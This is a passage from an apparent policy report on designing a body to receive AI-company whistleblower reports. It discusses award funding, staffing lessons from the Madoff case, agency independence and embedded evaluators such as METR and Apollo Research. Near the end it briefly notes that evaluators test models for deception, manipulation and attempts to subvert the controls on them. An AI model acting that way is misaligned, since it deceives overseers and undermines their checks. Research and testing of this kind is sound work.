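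### Criticisms of the SEC programme

Whistleblowers and their lawyers complain most that the SEC is slow and reluctant to pay awards. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received 396 applications for awards and issued 163 final orders. One order can settle several applications, so the gap overstates the backlog. In fiscal 2025 it paid 48 people and turned down 275. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* warned that continued reluctance to pay could reduce the number of tips.

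Some of the criticism was premature. Wang (2026) wrote *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* in August, before the fiscal year had ended. In Smoak's full-year figures, the average award was about $2.4 million, roughly twice the 2025 average but below the 2024 average of about $5.4 million. A few huge awards distort these averages; in 2024, for example, two people shared about $98 million.

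The SEC replies that it has to protect the programme from hopeless claims. It now uses a shorter procedure for straightforward refusals, and started 198 of these in fiscal 2025. It can also bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous award claims, and barred five people that year. These measures save time on bad claims, but a whistleblower who has lost their job still has to wait for the investigation, the sanction and the award decision.

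A second criticism, made by the legal scholar Alexander Platt in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), is that the SEC had in effect handed much of the work of sorting tips to private law firms, and that well-connected firms with repeat business did disproportionately well. Defenders of these firms can answer that an experienced lawyer rejects weak cases and knows what evidence investigators need. But a firm that is paid a share of awards will prefer cases with large fines. It would have little reason to help an AI worker whose report could prevent a disaster without leading to any penalty.

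Critics also say that rewards attract weak tips. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how many of them succeed. Companies would have less reason to obey the law if they expected fines either way, but an office that rejects false reports avoids this problem.

Rejecting unsound reports takes more work than that reply suggests. Suppose a reward doubles the number of sound reports in the triage example to 200 but triples the unsound ones to 2,700. The same screening would pass 180 sound reports and 540 unsound ones. If investigators still had time for only 270 cases and could not tell which were better, they would find about 68 sound reports, down from 90. A body that offers rewards without hiring more investigators could therefore find fewer sound reports.

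Awards also take up staff time. The SEC's Office of the Whistleblower had about 30 people in 2024, including 18 lawyers below management level, and much of their work was deciding who should be paid. A small AI body might prefer to have that many experts investigate dangers instead.

### Funding awards for AI reports

Like the office that Beri and Baker propose, the SEC pays nothing for a report of a danger that breaks no law. Even when a company breaks the law, the fine may be too small to qualify for an award. The maximum fine for a single violation of California's SB 53 would fall just short of the SEC's threshold. EU fines are much larger. If the EU paid the same percentages as the SEC, which it does not, a €15 million fine would yield an award of €1.5 million to €4.5 million. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, a 3% fine would be €300 million, and the award could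 reach €90 million.

Beri and Baker draw on work by the economist Yehonatan Givati, who found that the best reward rises with what the company gains by breaking the law and what the whistleblower loses by reporting. Both are high in AI, so Beri and Baker suggest paying more than 30% unless fines are already large enough. The reward must stay below the fine, or an employee and a company could break the law together, report it and split the profit.

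Income from fines is unstable. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, compared with $8.2 billion in 2024, though more than half of the earlier sum came from one case. The SEC can smooth out some of this variation because it pays awards from a fund of past sanctions, which held about $319 million in September 2025, whereas a new AI body would start with an empty fund.

Lawmakers could separate payment from punishment in several ways:

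| Type of payment | When the reporter gets it | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a fine | After a company pays a large enough fine | The company that broke the law | Nothing for a danger that breaks no law |
| Fixed payment | When the body confirms important information | Taxpayers | May be too small for highly paid staff |
| Levy-funded award | When the body confirms a serious danger | All frontier developers, through a yearly charge | Hard to value a disaster that did not happen |
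| Income support | When someone loses pay after a reasonable report | Taxpayers or a levy | Does not reward people who keep their jobs |

A fixed payment would be the simplest to run. But $200,000 is only about four months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer, based on the self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite. That amount might fall into the range that Feldman and Lobel warn about, large enough to make reporting look like a transaction but too small to make it financially worthwhile.

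A levy on developers could pay for larger awards. If five developers each paid $4 million a year, the fund would have $20 million, enough for six awards of $2 million and a year's support for 32 people at $250,000 each. Every developer should pay regardless of how many of its staff report, so that no company saves money by discouraging reports. The body would need to publish rules for judging reports by how serious the danger looked at the time and how much the information helped. Otherwise people would have a reason to wait until the danger looked more serious.

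Income support is the best place to start. It addresses the loss that staff fear, does not depend on a fine, and gives nobody a reason to invent a danger, since a person who reports and keeps their job gets nothing. A payment of $250,000 would roughly replace a year's cash salary for the median engineer, though not their shares. Support should begin once the person shows that they made a reasonable report and lost income soon afterwards, because waiting for a retaliation claim to be decided would leave them without help when they need it. If they are later awarded back pay, they could repay the fund. Lawmakers could add levy-funded awards after the body has shown that it can assess reports reliably.

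The tester in the invented case would earn nothing under the SEC's formula. Under a levy-funded scheme, the body could pay once it found the shortened test in the company's records, even if its own 60 attempts showed nothing dangerous, because the information was accurate and worth checking. The body might reduce the award because the tester ran some of the shortened tests, but the reduction should be small because the tester was following instructions. If the company dismissed the tester, income support could begin long before anyone knew whether the model was safe.

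## The staff such a body would need

Harry Markopolos, a fraud investigator, first warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff in May 2000. Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money while claiming to earn steady profits by trading shares and options. Markopolos wrote to the agency again in 2001, 2005, 2007 and 2008, but the scheme ended only when Madoff ran out of money and confessed in December 2008.

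Markopolos worked for a competing firm, so he had no inside information. In the House Committee on Financial Services' *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009), he testified that he suspected fraud within five minutes, because Madoff's returns rose in a straight line while the market went up and down. He said four hours of modelling gave him a mathematical proof. He also spent about 20 minutes looking up in the Wall Street Journal how many of the relevant options existed, and found that Madoff would have needed several times that number. He estimated that the scheme held less than $7 billion when he first wrote and $50 billion at the end.

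### How the SEC misread the warnings

The SEC's inspector general counted six substantive complaints about Madoff from various sources between 1992 and 2008 (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). The agency carried out two investigations and three examinations but never checked Madoff's trades with an independent third party.

Markopolos's 2005 complaint listed about 30 warning signs. According to Kotz, the relatively inexperienced staff who handled it did not appreciate the analysis and doubted it almost immediately. They spent most of their time on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser, and turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence. At one point they asked an industry regulator whether Madoff held any options on a certain date, learned that he held none, and took no further steps. The attorney who did most of the work had recently graduated from law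 school, had joined the SEC 19 months earlier and had never led an investigation, according to the inspector general, as quoted by Benefits Canada.

An examination in 2004 went wrong because the examiners looked for the wrong kind of misconduct. A hedge fund manager had questioned whether Madoff was really trading options in the volumes he claimed, but the examiners looked for front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of its own customers' orders. Their supervisor, quoted by the law firm Cooley, explained that this "was the area of expertise for my crew". Nobody asked the SEC's own specialists in investment advisers for help, though the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) found that they would have known to verify the returns and find out who held the assets.

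Some SEC staff did understand the warnings. Markopolos testified that Ed Manion, a Boston official with 25 years of industry experience, repeatedly took the case to his superiors, who ignored him. Another Boston official checked the evidence, found irregularities and put Markopolos in touch with the New York office, which had jurisdiction. A receiving body therefore has to give its experts authority as well as hire them. At a minimum, an expert who thinks a report is sound should be able to stop a manager from closing it.

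The failed inquiries also helped Madoff, who reassured hesitant investors by telling them that the SEC had examined his business. An AI company could use an inconclusive review in the same way, so the receiving body should forbid companies from citing a closed case as proof that a model is safe.

Kotz was considering several remedies that an AI body could adopt with little change. The agency could not drop a complaint until someone experienced in the subject had read it. Staff would interview the source of any credible and compelling complaint in depth, and managers would choose investigators who knew the subject. The later review added that managers should not choose a team simply because its members are available, and that a senior official from outside the team should check its plan.

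### The skills an AI body needs

Ganz and Koch recommend that every agency receiving reports about AI have technical expertise or ready access to it. The work also requires more than technical knowledge.

| Skill | What the body needs it for |
|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Judging whether a company's test could have found the danger, and designing and running a new one |
| Computer security | Assessing reports of break-ins or stolen models, keeping a model contained during tests, and protecting the body's own files |
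| Biology and chemistry | Deciding whether a model's answers would really help someone make a weapon |
| Interviewing | Separating what the reporter saw from what they inferred, and questioning managers without exposing the reporter |
| Employment and trade-secret law | Explaining what people may disclose, and preserving evidence for a retaliation claim |
| Support for reporters | Staying in touch with people under great stress, and arranging medical help or protection |

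The body would use model evaluation more often than any other skill. It might need a biologist only a few times a year, but the biologist would have to be available within a day or two.

Even a small agency should provide support for reporters, because it affects the quality of the evidence as well as their welfare. Beri and Baker thought that distress probably affected whistleblowers' decisions, and at least four of the 30 people they studied received death threats. An interviewer who is unprepared for distress may mistake a confused account for a false one. The support worker should not also investigate the case, because reporters need to be able to admit doubts and fears without creating evidence.

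The 2009 review criticised SEC examiners for failing to see Madoff's agitation, secrecy and anger as signs of deceit. But a frightened employee, or a manager honestly worried about trade secrets, may also be agitated and secretive. Interviewers should treat such behaviour as a good reason to check a statement against records, but as poor evidence that the statement is false.

### Checking a disputed safety test

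Suppose someone reports that a company cut a safety test short. A reviewer who knows how such tests work would ask for:

- the test plan, with the date of every change and the reason given for it
- a log of every attempt, including any that the company stopped or excluded
- the exact version of the model tested, to compare with the version in use
- the settings, such as the time limit, the tools the model could use, and whether its safeguards were on
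- results from the same test on earlier models
- drafts of the public announcement.

The test settings can matter as much as the number of attempts. If a model's safeguards make it refuse a hacking task, the log will show a failure even though the model may be able to do the task. A lawyer who read only the summary would see "failed" whether the model had refused the task or been unable to do it.

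The reviewer should also get some of the evidence from outside the company. In 1992 the SEC wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which would have shown whether Madoff's trades had happened, but it got them from Madoff instead of the depository. Kotz thought that asking the depository directly would very probably have exposed the fraud. If an AI company rents its computers, the cloud provider's usage records could show roughly how much testing took place. If the company owns them, the body may have to rerun the test.

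In the invented case, the company might reply that ten long attempts are better than twenty short ones. That could be an honest disagreement about test design, and the logs would help to settle it. The company has a point if the time limit doubled and the model was still making progress when earlier attempts ran out of time, but not if the limit stayed the same. The reviewer can also calculate what ten attempts could rule out. A model that fails all ten could still plausibly have a success rate as high as 26%, compared with 14% after twenty failures (95% upper limits). Concealment leaves different evidence, such as missing logs, a justification that managers wrote only after the body's first letter, or a draft announcement from which someone deleted the number of attempts. The managers may have cut the test because they were short of time and been dishonest only when they described it, but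 the body can run the full test without settling their motives first.

### Pay and recruitment

People who can do this work earn far more at AI companies than in government. In December 2025 CAISSI, then called CAISI, advertised for a scientist to design and run evaluations of AI systems. *Apply on USAJobs*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, gives a salary of $120,579 to $195,200. The top of that range is about 35% of the median pay that Anthropic engineers report. Even without their shares, those engineers would earn roughly $240,000 to $312,000. These figures cover only one company, but the gap is too large to be explained by that alone. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing that people with testing expertise are especially hard to recruit because they can easily earn more elsewhere.

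A small body could afford to narrow the pay gap. Paying six evaluators $300,000 each would cost about $630,000 a year more than paying them the top of the advertised range. Congress would probably have to exempt the body from normal federal pay scales to allow this.

Britain's experience suggests that pay is not decisive. The UK AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff (a figure reported by AI Directory), including former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many experts will accept less money for work they think important, provided they believe the organisation will last and will use what they find. They have less reason to believe this of CAISI, the institute's US counterpart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported departures and the lack of a permanent leader, and put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of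 the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports a smaller funding gap: the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

CAISI also requires its staff to be US citizens and to work in person. A receiving body with the same rules would exclude many of the foreign researchers at American AI companies from its staff, although it could offer them part-time advisory roles if its security rules allowed.

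The body should also test what applicants can do. The SEC's inspector general wanted half of the examination staff to hold a relevant professional certificate within three years. AI evaluation is too new for certificates to be as useful. Practical exercises before hiring, also proposed for the SEC, would work better. Applicants could review the records of a safety test with several planted flaws and explain what they would ask the company for.

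### Permanent staff and borrowed experts

Permanent staff can respond at once, and people who report risks have to trust fewer strangers. But if few serious reports arrive, specialists may get bored, or may fall behind because testing methods change quickly. They could spend part of their time running their own model tests, which would also give the body the routine work it needs to disguise inquiries prompted by a report.

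Secondment, in which another employer lends someone for six months or a year, brings in recent experience. Universities and other agencies are the safest lenders. Someone on loan from a frontier developer would know current practice very well, but would read rivals' secrets, and perhaps complaints about their own managers, before returning to that developer.

An on-call panel suits rare specialities. The 20-minute options check shows how much a short consultation with the right person can achieve. Ganz and Koch's phrase "ready access" would leave room for an agency to rely on something like AIWI's Third Opinion, but panel members would need to see confidential material. They should therefore have a legal duty of secrecy and see only the part of a report that concerns their question. There is also a risk that staff won't consult the panel. The SEC examiners did not consult the right specialists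 in their own agency, so the receiving body should require an expert's signature before anyone closes a technical report.

Evaluation organisations such as METR could supply tools and staff under contract, and could probably rerun a test sooner than a new agency. But because they depend on developers for access to models, they may be reluctant to embarrass one. An evaluator should never review a report about a test that it ran or approved. With so few evaluators, the body would need contracts with at least two.

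CAISSI is the obvious American agency to borrow from. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six teams, including ones for cyber capabilities, chemistry and biology, and the security of AI agents, so the centre covers most of the technical skills in the table. But it had no vacancies in September 2026 and may have few people to spare. It also tests companies' models by voluntary agreement, and the companies might stop volunteering if its staff began investigating them on the basis of insider reports. A receiving body could reduce this risk by asking CAISSI for test methods and general advice, and keeping the investigation separate. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* has also advertised guest researcher posts and collaborations with nonprofits, and a receiving body could offer both.

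The UK institute has more people and a stronger public record. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in documents published with several recent models, credited the institute with finding multiple vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. But the institute is part of a foreign government, so American trade-secret immunity might not cover a worker who sent test records directly to it. A US body could ask the institute about a method without sending the records, or share them under an agreement between the two governments.

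The body would probably do best with a small permanent team of evaluators, security specialists, interviewers and lawyers, and with experts in biology and other rare specialties on call. The permanent team would keep control of every case, so the on-call experts could advise on a report but not close it.

### Shares, former employers and future jobs

The best-qualified reviewers are likely to have worked at a frontier developer, and so to have friends there and often to own shares in it. At Anthropic's reported median pay, an engineer would receive roughly $1 million to $1.3 million in shares over four years, even if the shares never rose in value. That is at least five years' salary at the top of CAISSI's advertised range.

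US law already bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. Ethics rules also generally keep them off cases involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency decides otherwise. A nonprofit body would have to write its own conflict-of-interest rules.

Reviewers should sell their shares in all frontier AI developers before they start, although they could keep broad investment funds. A rule that covered only shares in the company under investigation would be too narrow, because rivals may gain if the body halts that company's model. People who aren't yet free to sell their shares could help design tests but should have no part in individual cases.

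Rules on former and future employers can be narrower, because a ban covering the whole industry would exclude almost everyone with recent experience. A former OpenAI employee could review a report about Google DeepMind, for example, but should not review reports about OpenAI for perhaps two years. The body could require reviewers who leave to wait a year before joining any company whose case they had handled. It might have to pay them for part of that year so that the rule doesn't discourage good candidates from applying.

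To limit the revolving door between regulators and industry, Markopolos told Congress to hire people near the end of successful careers, who had already made their money and would not go back to industry. This would be harder in AI, because few people have spent a whole career evaluating advanced models, and those who have already made their money are the most likely to own shares in AI companies.

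Inexperience harmed the SEC's Madoff investigation far more than conflicts of interest did, so strict conflict-of-interest rules would not have saved it. An assistant director in the examinations office had a relationship with Madoff's niece and later married her, but Kotz found that this had not influenced the examinations. He also found no evidence that senior officials had interfered. Markopolos disagreed to some extent, since he thought the SEC was captive to the industry and afraid of Madoff. Kotz's findings deserve more weight because they rest on 140 interviews and sworn testimonies and a search of about 3.7 million emails. If a conflict rule would leave a case without a competent reviewer, the body should keep the conflicted reviewer, disclose the conflict to an outside ethics official and add a second reviewer, rather than give the case to someone who cannot understand it.

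AI researchers also form a small social circle, as Beri and Baker point out. A reviewer might recognise the reporter's phrasing, or have lived with the manager accused in the report. The body's staff should have to declare friendships as well as shareholdings, and the few people who know a reporter's name should check those declarations before assigning the case.

### How many people

A rough estimate of the body's size takes two steps. The number of reports a year is the number of eligible workers multiplied by the share who report each year. The number of reviewers needed is that figure multiplied by the hours each report takes, divided by the hours a reviewer works in a year.

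The figures below are illustrative. There is no official count of people at frontier developers who might see a danger, so the table uses an assumed total of 10,000, including contractors and outside testers. The reporting rates come from the NRC's 2024 counts of allegations from people working on site. The low rate is based on the median plant, which had three allegations, and the high rate on Saint Lucie, which had 20. If a plant has about 700 workers, these counts equal about 4 and 29 reports per 1,000 workers.

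Markopolos's case is a very loose guide to how many hours a report would take. His proof took four hours, and he agreed with a congressman that his team's whole investigation had taken several hundred. The table assumes 40 hours for most reports and 400 for the quarter that need a full investigation, an average of 130. It also assumes each reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for casework after leave and training.

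| | Low reporting rate | High reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible workers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reports a year | 43 | 286 |
| Average hours per report | 130 | 130 |
| Total hours | 5,590 | 37,180 |
| Reviewers needed | About 4 | About 25 |

If half of the reports needed a full investigation, the body would need about six reviewers at the low rate and 42 at the high one. Doubling the number of eligible workers would double every estimate. The reporting rate is the most uncertain figure. Nuclear workers have had decades to learn about the NRC, so a new AI body might receive fewer reports at first. It might instead receive more if AI staff have more to report.

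Beri and Baker cite a figure of 30 to 50 employees for the SEC's whistleblower programme, which receives tens of thousands of tips. That would leave only two or three hours for each tip, although other SEC staff read them too. An expert could recognise an obviously weak report about AI in that time, but could not check a safety test.

At the low rate, the body's size would depend more on the range of skills it needs than on the number of reports. Four reviewers could handle 43 reports, but they would be too few to cover evaluation, security and interviewing, and to answer urgent reports within 24 hours, when staff are on holiday. A workable minimum might be four evaluators, two security specialists, two interviewers, two lawyers, a support worker and a director. At $300,000 each, including overheads, these 12 people would cost $3.6 million a year. At the high rate, 25 reviewers and eight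 other staff would cost $9.9 million a year, almost as much as CAISSI's entire allocation.

Lawmakers could start with the 12 staff and set aside money for contractors. A sudden jump in reports from one large AI company, like the jump at Saint Lucie, could overwhelm a small team long before it could hire more people.

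## Independence from companies, from government and from enforcement

Even a well-staffed receiving body can fail if it depends on people who would rather not hear a report. A company may want to suppress the report, and a government may want to protect a company it favours or punish one it dislikes. An enforcement agency may want to identify the reporter as a witness or a suspect. The body therefore needs independence from all three, and a safeguard against one may not protect it from the others.

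In each relationship, independence depends on who controls five things:

- the appointment and removal of the body's leaders
- its budget
- what it publishes
- its access to records, models and staff
- its right to open an inquiry.

### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI can't regulate companies, so its usefulness depends on whether people trust its test results. In November 2026, ABC News carried an Associated Press story in which two former government officials said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

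The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. In a statement, it said that President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force (he prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI") and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the move was necessary because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but one source was defending the change, which makes it more likely that control is shifting. Neither account describes anyone altering a test result.

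CAISSI was already weak on two of the five points. Its director was hired in April 2026 and lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has filled in since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. An employee who believed CAISSI had approved a dangerous model could reasonably wonder who would read their report.

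Companies also have a stake in the body's independence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models in the summer of 2026. Officials reached that decision in a series of hurried phone calls with the company's executives. If the receiving body answered to those same officials, a company could reasonably suspect that the officials were using an insider's report as a pretext.

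### What happened to the NRC

The NRC had long been one of the most independent agencies in the US government. In February 2025, President Trump signed an order that brought independent agencies under White House supervision. NPR's *Trump tightens control of independent agency overseeing nuclear safety* (2025) reports that the NRC's five commissioners now vote on a safety rule in a closed session and send it to the White House, which has up to 90 days to review and change it. The public sees the votes only after the rule is final, and may never learn what the White House changed. If the NRC and the White House can't agree, the president decides, the NRC told Camacho (*How the NRC lost its independence*, 2026).

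In May 2025 a second order, the White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, directed the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to cut its expert committee on reactor safety to the minimum the law requires.

In June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in an email that gave no reason. A White House spokesperson told reporters that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Bradley Crowell, another Democratic commissioner, later told lawmakers that he could lose his job any day "for reasons unknown" (E&E News' *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions*).

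Within a year the agency had also lost more than 10% of its staff. Three serving officials told Camacho that the agency made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power. Congress had separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in the 1970s to avoid this conflict of interest.

The administration replies that the president heads the executive branch and that excessive regulation has held nuclear power back. Some outside experts agree that the NRC was too cautious. But White House review has also slowed some decisions. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, but it was still at the White House in February 2026.

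None of these accounts describes political interference with a worker's allegation, but political pressure could still affect one indirectly. NRC staff are supposed to recommend delaying a licence if an open allegation is serious enough, but they now face 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs, and the commissioners they work for could be dismissed over an unwelcome decision. An AI body would face similar pressure if a report might delay a model that the government wanted.

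### *Trump v. Slaughter*

For decades, Congress tried to protect agencies such as the NRC from this kind of pressure by limiting the president's power to dismiss their leaders. The Supreme Court largely ended that practice on 29 June 2026.

The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection and competition law, and a statute let the president remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump removed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the statute was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection.

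The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them. An AI agency that could fine a developer or halt a model would almost certainly be using executive power too.

The Court did not define the limits of executive power. It acknowledged that some powers "of an investigative and informative nature" might do no more than assist Congress, and that Congress can set up independent agencies to help with its own work. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in its summary *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), reads the opinion as leaving room for agencies in the legislative branch. But the majority also described the FTC's investigative powers as quintessentially executive.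 Congress could therefore probably protect the head of an office that advises staff, takes their reports and informs lawmakers. This protection would be much less certain to survive if the office could also force companies to hand over records.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let a governor of the Federal Reserve keep her job while she challenged her removal. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains that the majority relied on the long American tradition of keeping monetary policy away from presidents. A new AI agency would have no such history to rely on, even if the practical case for its independence were strong.

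#### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Senate can still refuse to confirm a nominee and that Congress can still impose procedures on an agency. Examples include a quorum (a minimum number of members who must be present) and a supermajority vote that requires support from members of both parties.

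Requiring a supermajority to act could paralyze a body that handles emergencies. If a five-member board needed four votes, a president could block it by dismissing two members and leaving their seats empty. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in 2025 after Trump removed a member. Congress should instead require a supermajority to close a serious case or withhold a finding, and let one official respond to an urgent report.

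Publication deadlines would be harder to defeat. The law could require the body to send Congress its findings on every serious case within a fixed time, with trade secrets and the identities of staff who made reports in a restricted annex. It could also require a president who removes the director to explain why to Congress and to name an acting director from the body's senior staff. The president could still dismiss the director, but could not easily suppress an open case.

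### Embedded evaluators

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators already understand safety tests, and they may be nearby when an employee begins to worry.

In late September 2026, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose four commitments include partnering with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", as Koch recounts, so a company that ignored them would face no legal penalty. The administration has not said how it will monitor the commitments.

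Anthropic went further two weeks later, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators got company equipment, workspace and internal tools.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR and three other organisations that study AI behaviour: Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The table compares the two companies' terms.

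| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access to internal tools | A separate agreed subject for each assessor |
| People and time | Six METR staff, continuing | Six people for four months from Apollo Research; a six-week pilot by Transluce |
| Publication | METR publishes its assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them | Assessors publish independently |
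| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Money and conflicts | Evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially | Assessors disclose conflicts, and cooling-off periods apply |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower publication rights than METR. Apparently only some of OpenAI's assessors are paid, since *OpenAI holt vier unabhängige Prüfer ins eigene Haus* (Dobler, 2026) specifies which ones are.

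#### The case for them

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders used to see a model too late, typically testing the finished version shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders also need to see how a company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, because many risks depend on these procedures as much as on the model.

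Embedded evaluators can also check what a company says in public against what it says in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from METR's review of an Anthropic risk report. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference is small, but without METR nobody outside the company would have known how close its estimate was to two.

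Brinsa complains that the public got METR's conclusion without most of the evidence behind it. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because details of a model's dangerous abilities could help attackers. Readers can judge a redacted report better if the evaluator may describe what is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Every evaluator's contract should include this right and let the evaluator disclose any refusal by the company to provide information.

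#### The case against relying on them

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and Gyges thinks METR has too few staff. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

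*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* said that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its access and resources have grown a great deal since then. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That money makes it easier for METR to do without any one company's fees, but it still needs access to the company's models.

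OpenAI's agreements show how much a company can narrow a voluntary promise. On 12 September, Sam Altman backed employee-level access for outside evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the November pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, whose terms are weaker than Altman's pledge.

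Gyges is right that these arrangements depend on the company's consent, but they can still be useful. An evaluator inside the company can find things that no outsider could, and a company that expelled it would attract suspicion. However, the company is most likely to withdraw its consent when an evaluator is about to publish something serious.

#### Can staff speak to them in confidence?

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on publication, disputes and discussions with employees. These rules are contract terms, and a contractual promise of confidentiality would not make a conversation a protected disclosure. Staff have recent reason to be cautious, because one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR.

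Anthropic supplied METR's team with company equipment, and an employer can usually read messages on its own systems. Evaluators should have a separate phone number and inbox that the company does not run. The contract should bar the company from asking who spoke to the evaluators, and should let evaluators report a concern to a government authority without the company's permission.

In the invented case, whether the evaluators could help the tester would depend on their scope. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* limits Transluce's work to alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research is studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. A shortened cyber-risk test might fall outside both subjects. An evaluator with employee-like access could look at the test logs, but would need to request such logs routinely so that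 no single request pointed to the tester.

Embedded evaluators are therefore useful as a first contact and a source of expert evidence, but staff also need a recipient that the company cannot send away.

### Evaluators that companies pay

A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers would require independent evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. According to Politico, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found certain kinds of imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could ask a federal judge to stop the model's release.

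This would be a real improvement on the accord, because the duty to report would not depend on the company's consent. The draft would also require companies to protect whistleblowers. But it has three weaknesses as a way to bring insiders' warnings to the government:

- The 72 hours begin when the evaluators finish their assessment, so they could find a danger halfway through and be under no deadline to report it.
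- The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A shortened test with an unknown result would hardly qualify.
- A payment that doesn't depend on the result can still influence it if the company chooses its evaluator.

Suppose an evaluator has three clients that each pay $4 million a year. A harsh report on one client would not reduce that year's fee, but the evaluator would lose a third of its income if the client hired someone else the following year. Its staff would know this while writing the report. TechCrunch, which also reported on the draft, questioned how the system would stop payments from influencing evaluations.

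Lawmakers could fund evaluators through a levy on AI companies and have a public official assign them, so that companies could not reward a lenient evaluator or drop a strict one. Evaluators should rotate every few years, although so few organisations are qualified that each would soon return to a company it had assessed before.

### Separation from enforcement

A receiving body must serve both people who fear punishment for their own mistakes and people who want a dishonest manager punished, so it needs a clear rule about what information it passes on.

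#### Separation by contract or by law

In aviation, an agreement between NASA and the FAA keeps the reporting system separate from enforcement. Two agencies can set up such an agreement in months and revise it as they learn, but they can also end it. Because the heads of both agencies answer to the president, the agreement offers no protection from the White House.

The NTSB's independence has a firmer basis. It used to belong to the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA, and conflicts arose when it investigated the FAA's part in accidents. A 1974 law made it fully separate. It investigates and recommends but does not regulate, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages, which encourages candour. Its separate status did not stop Trump from dismissing a board member in 2025.

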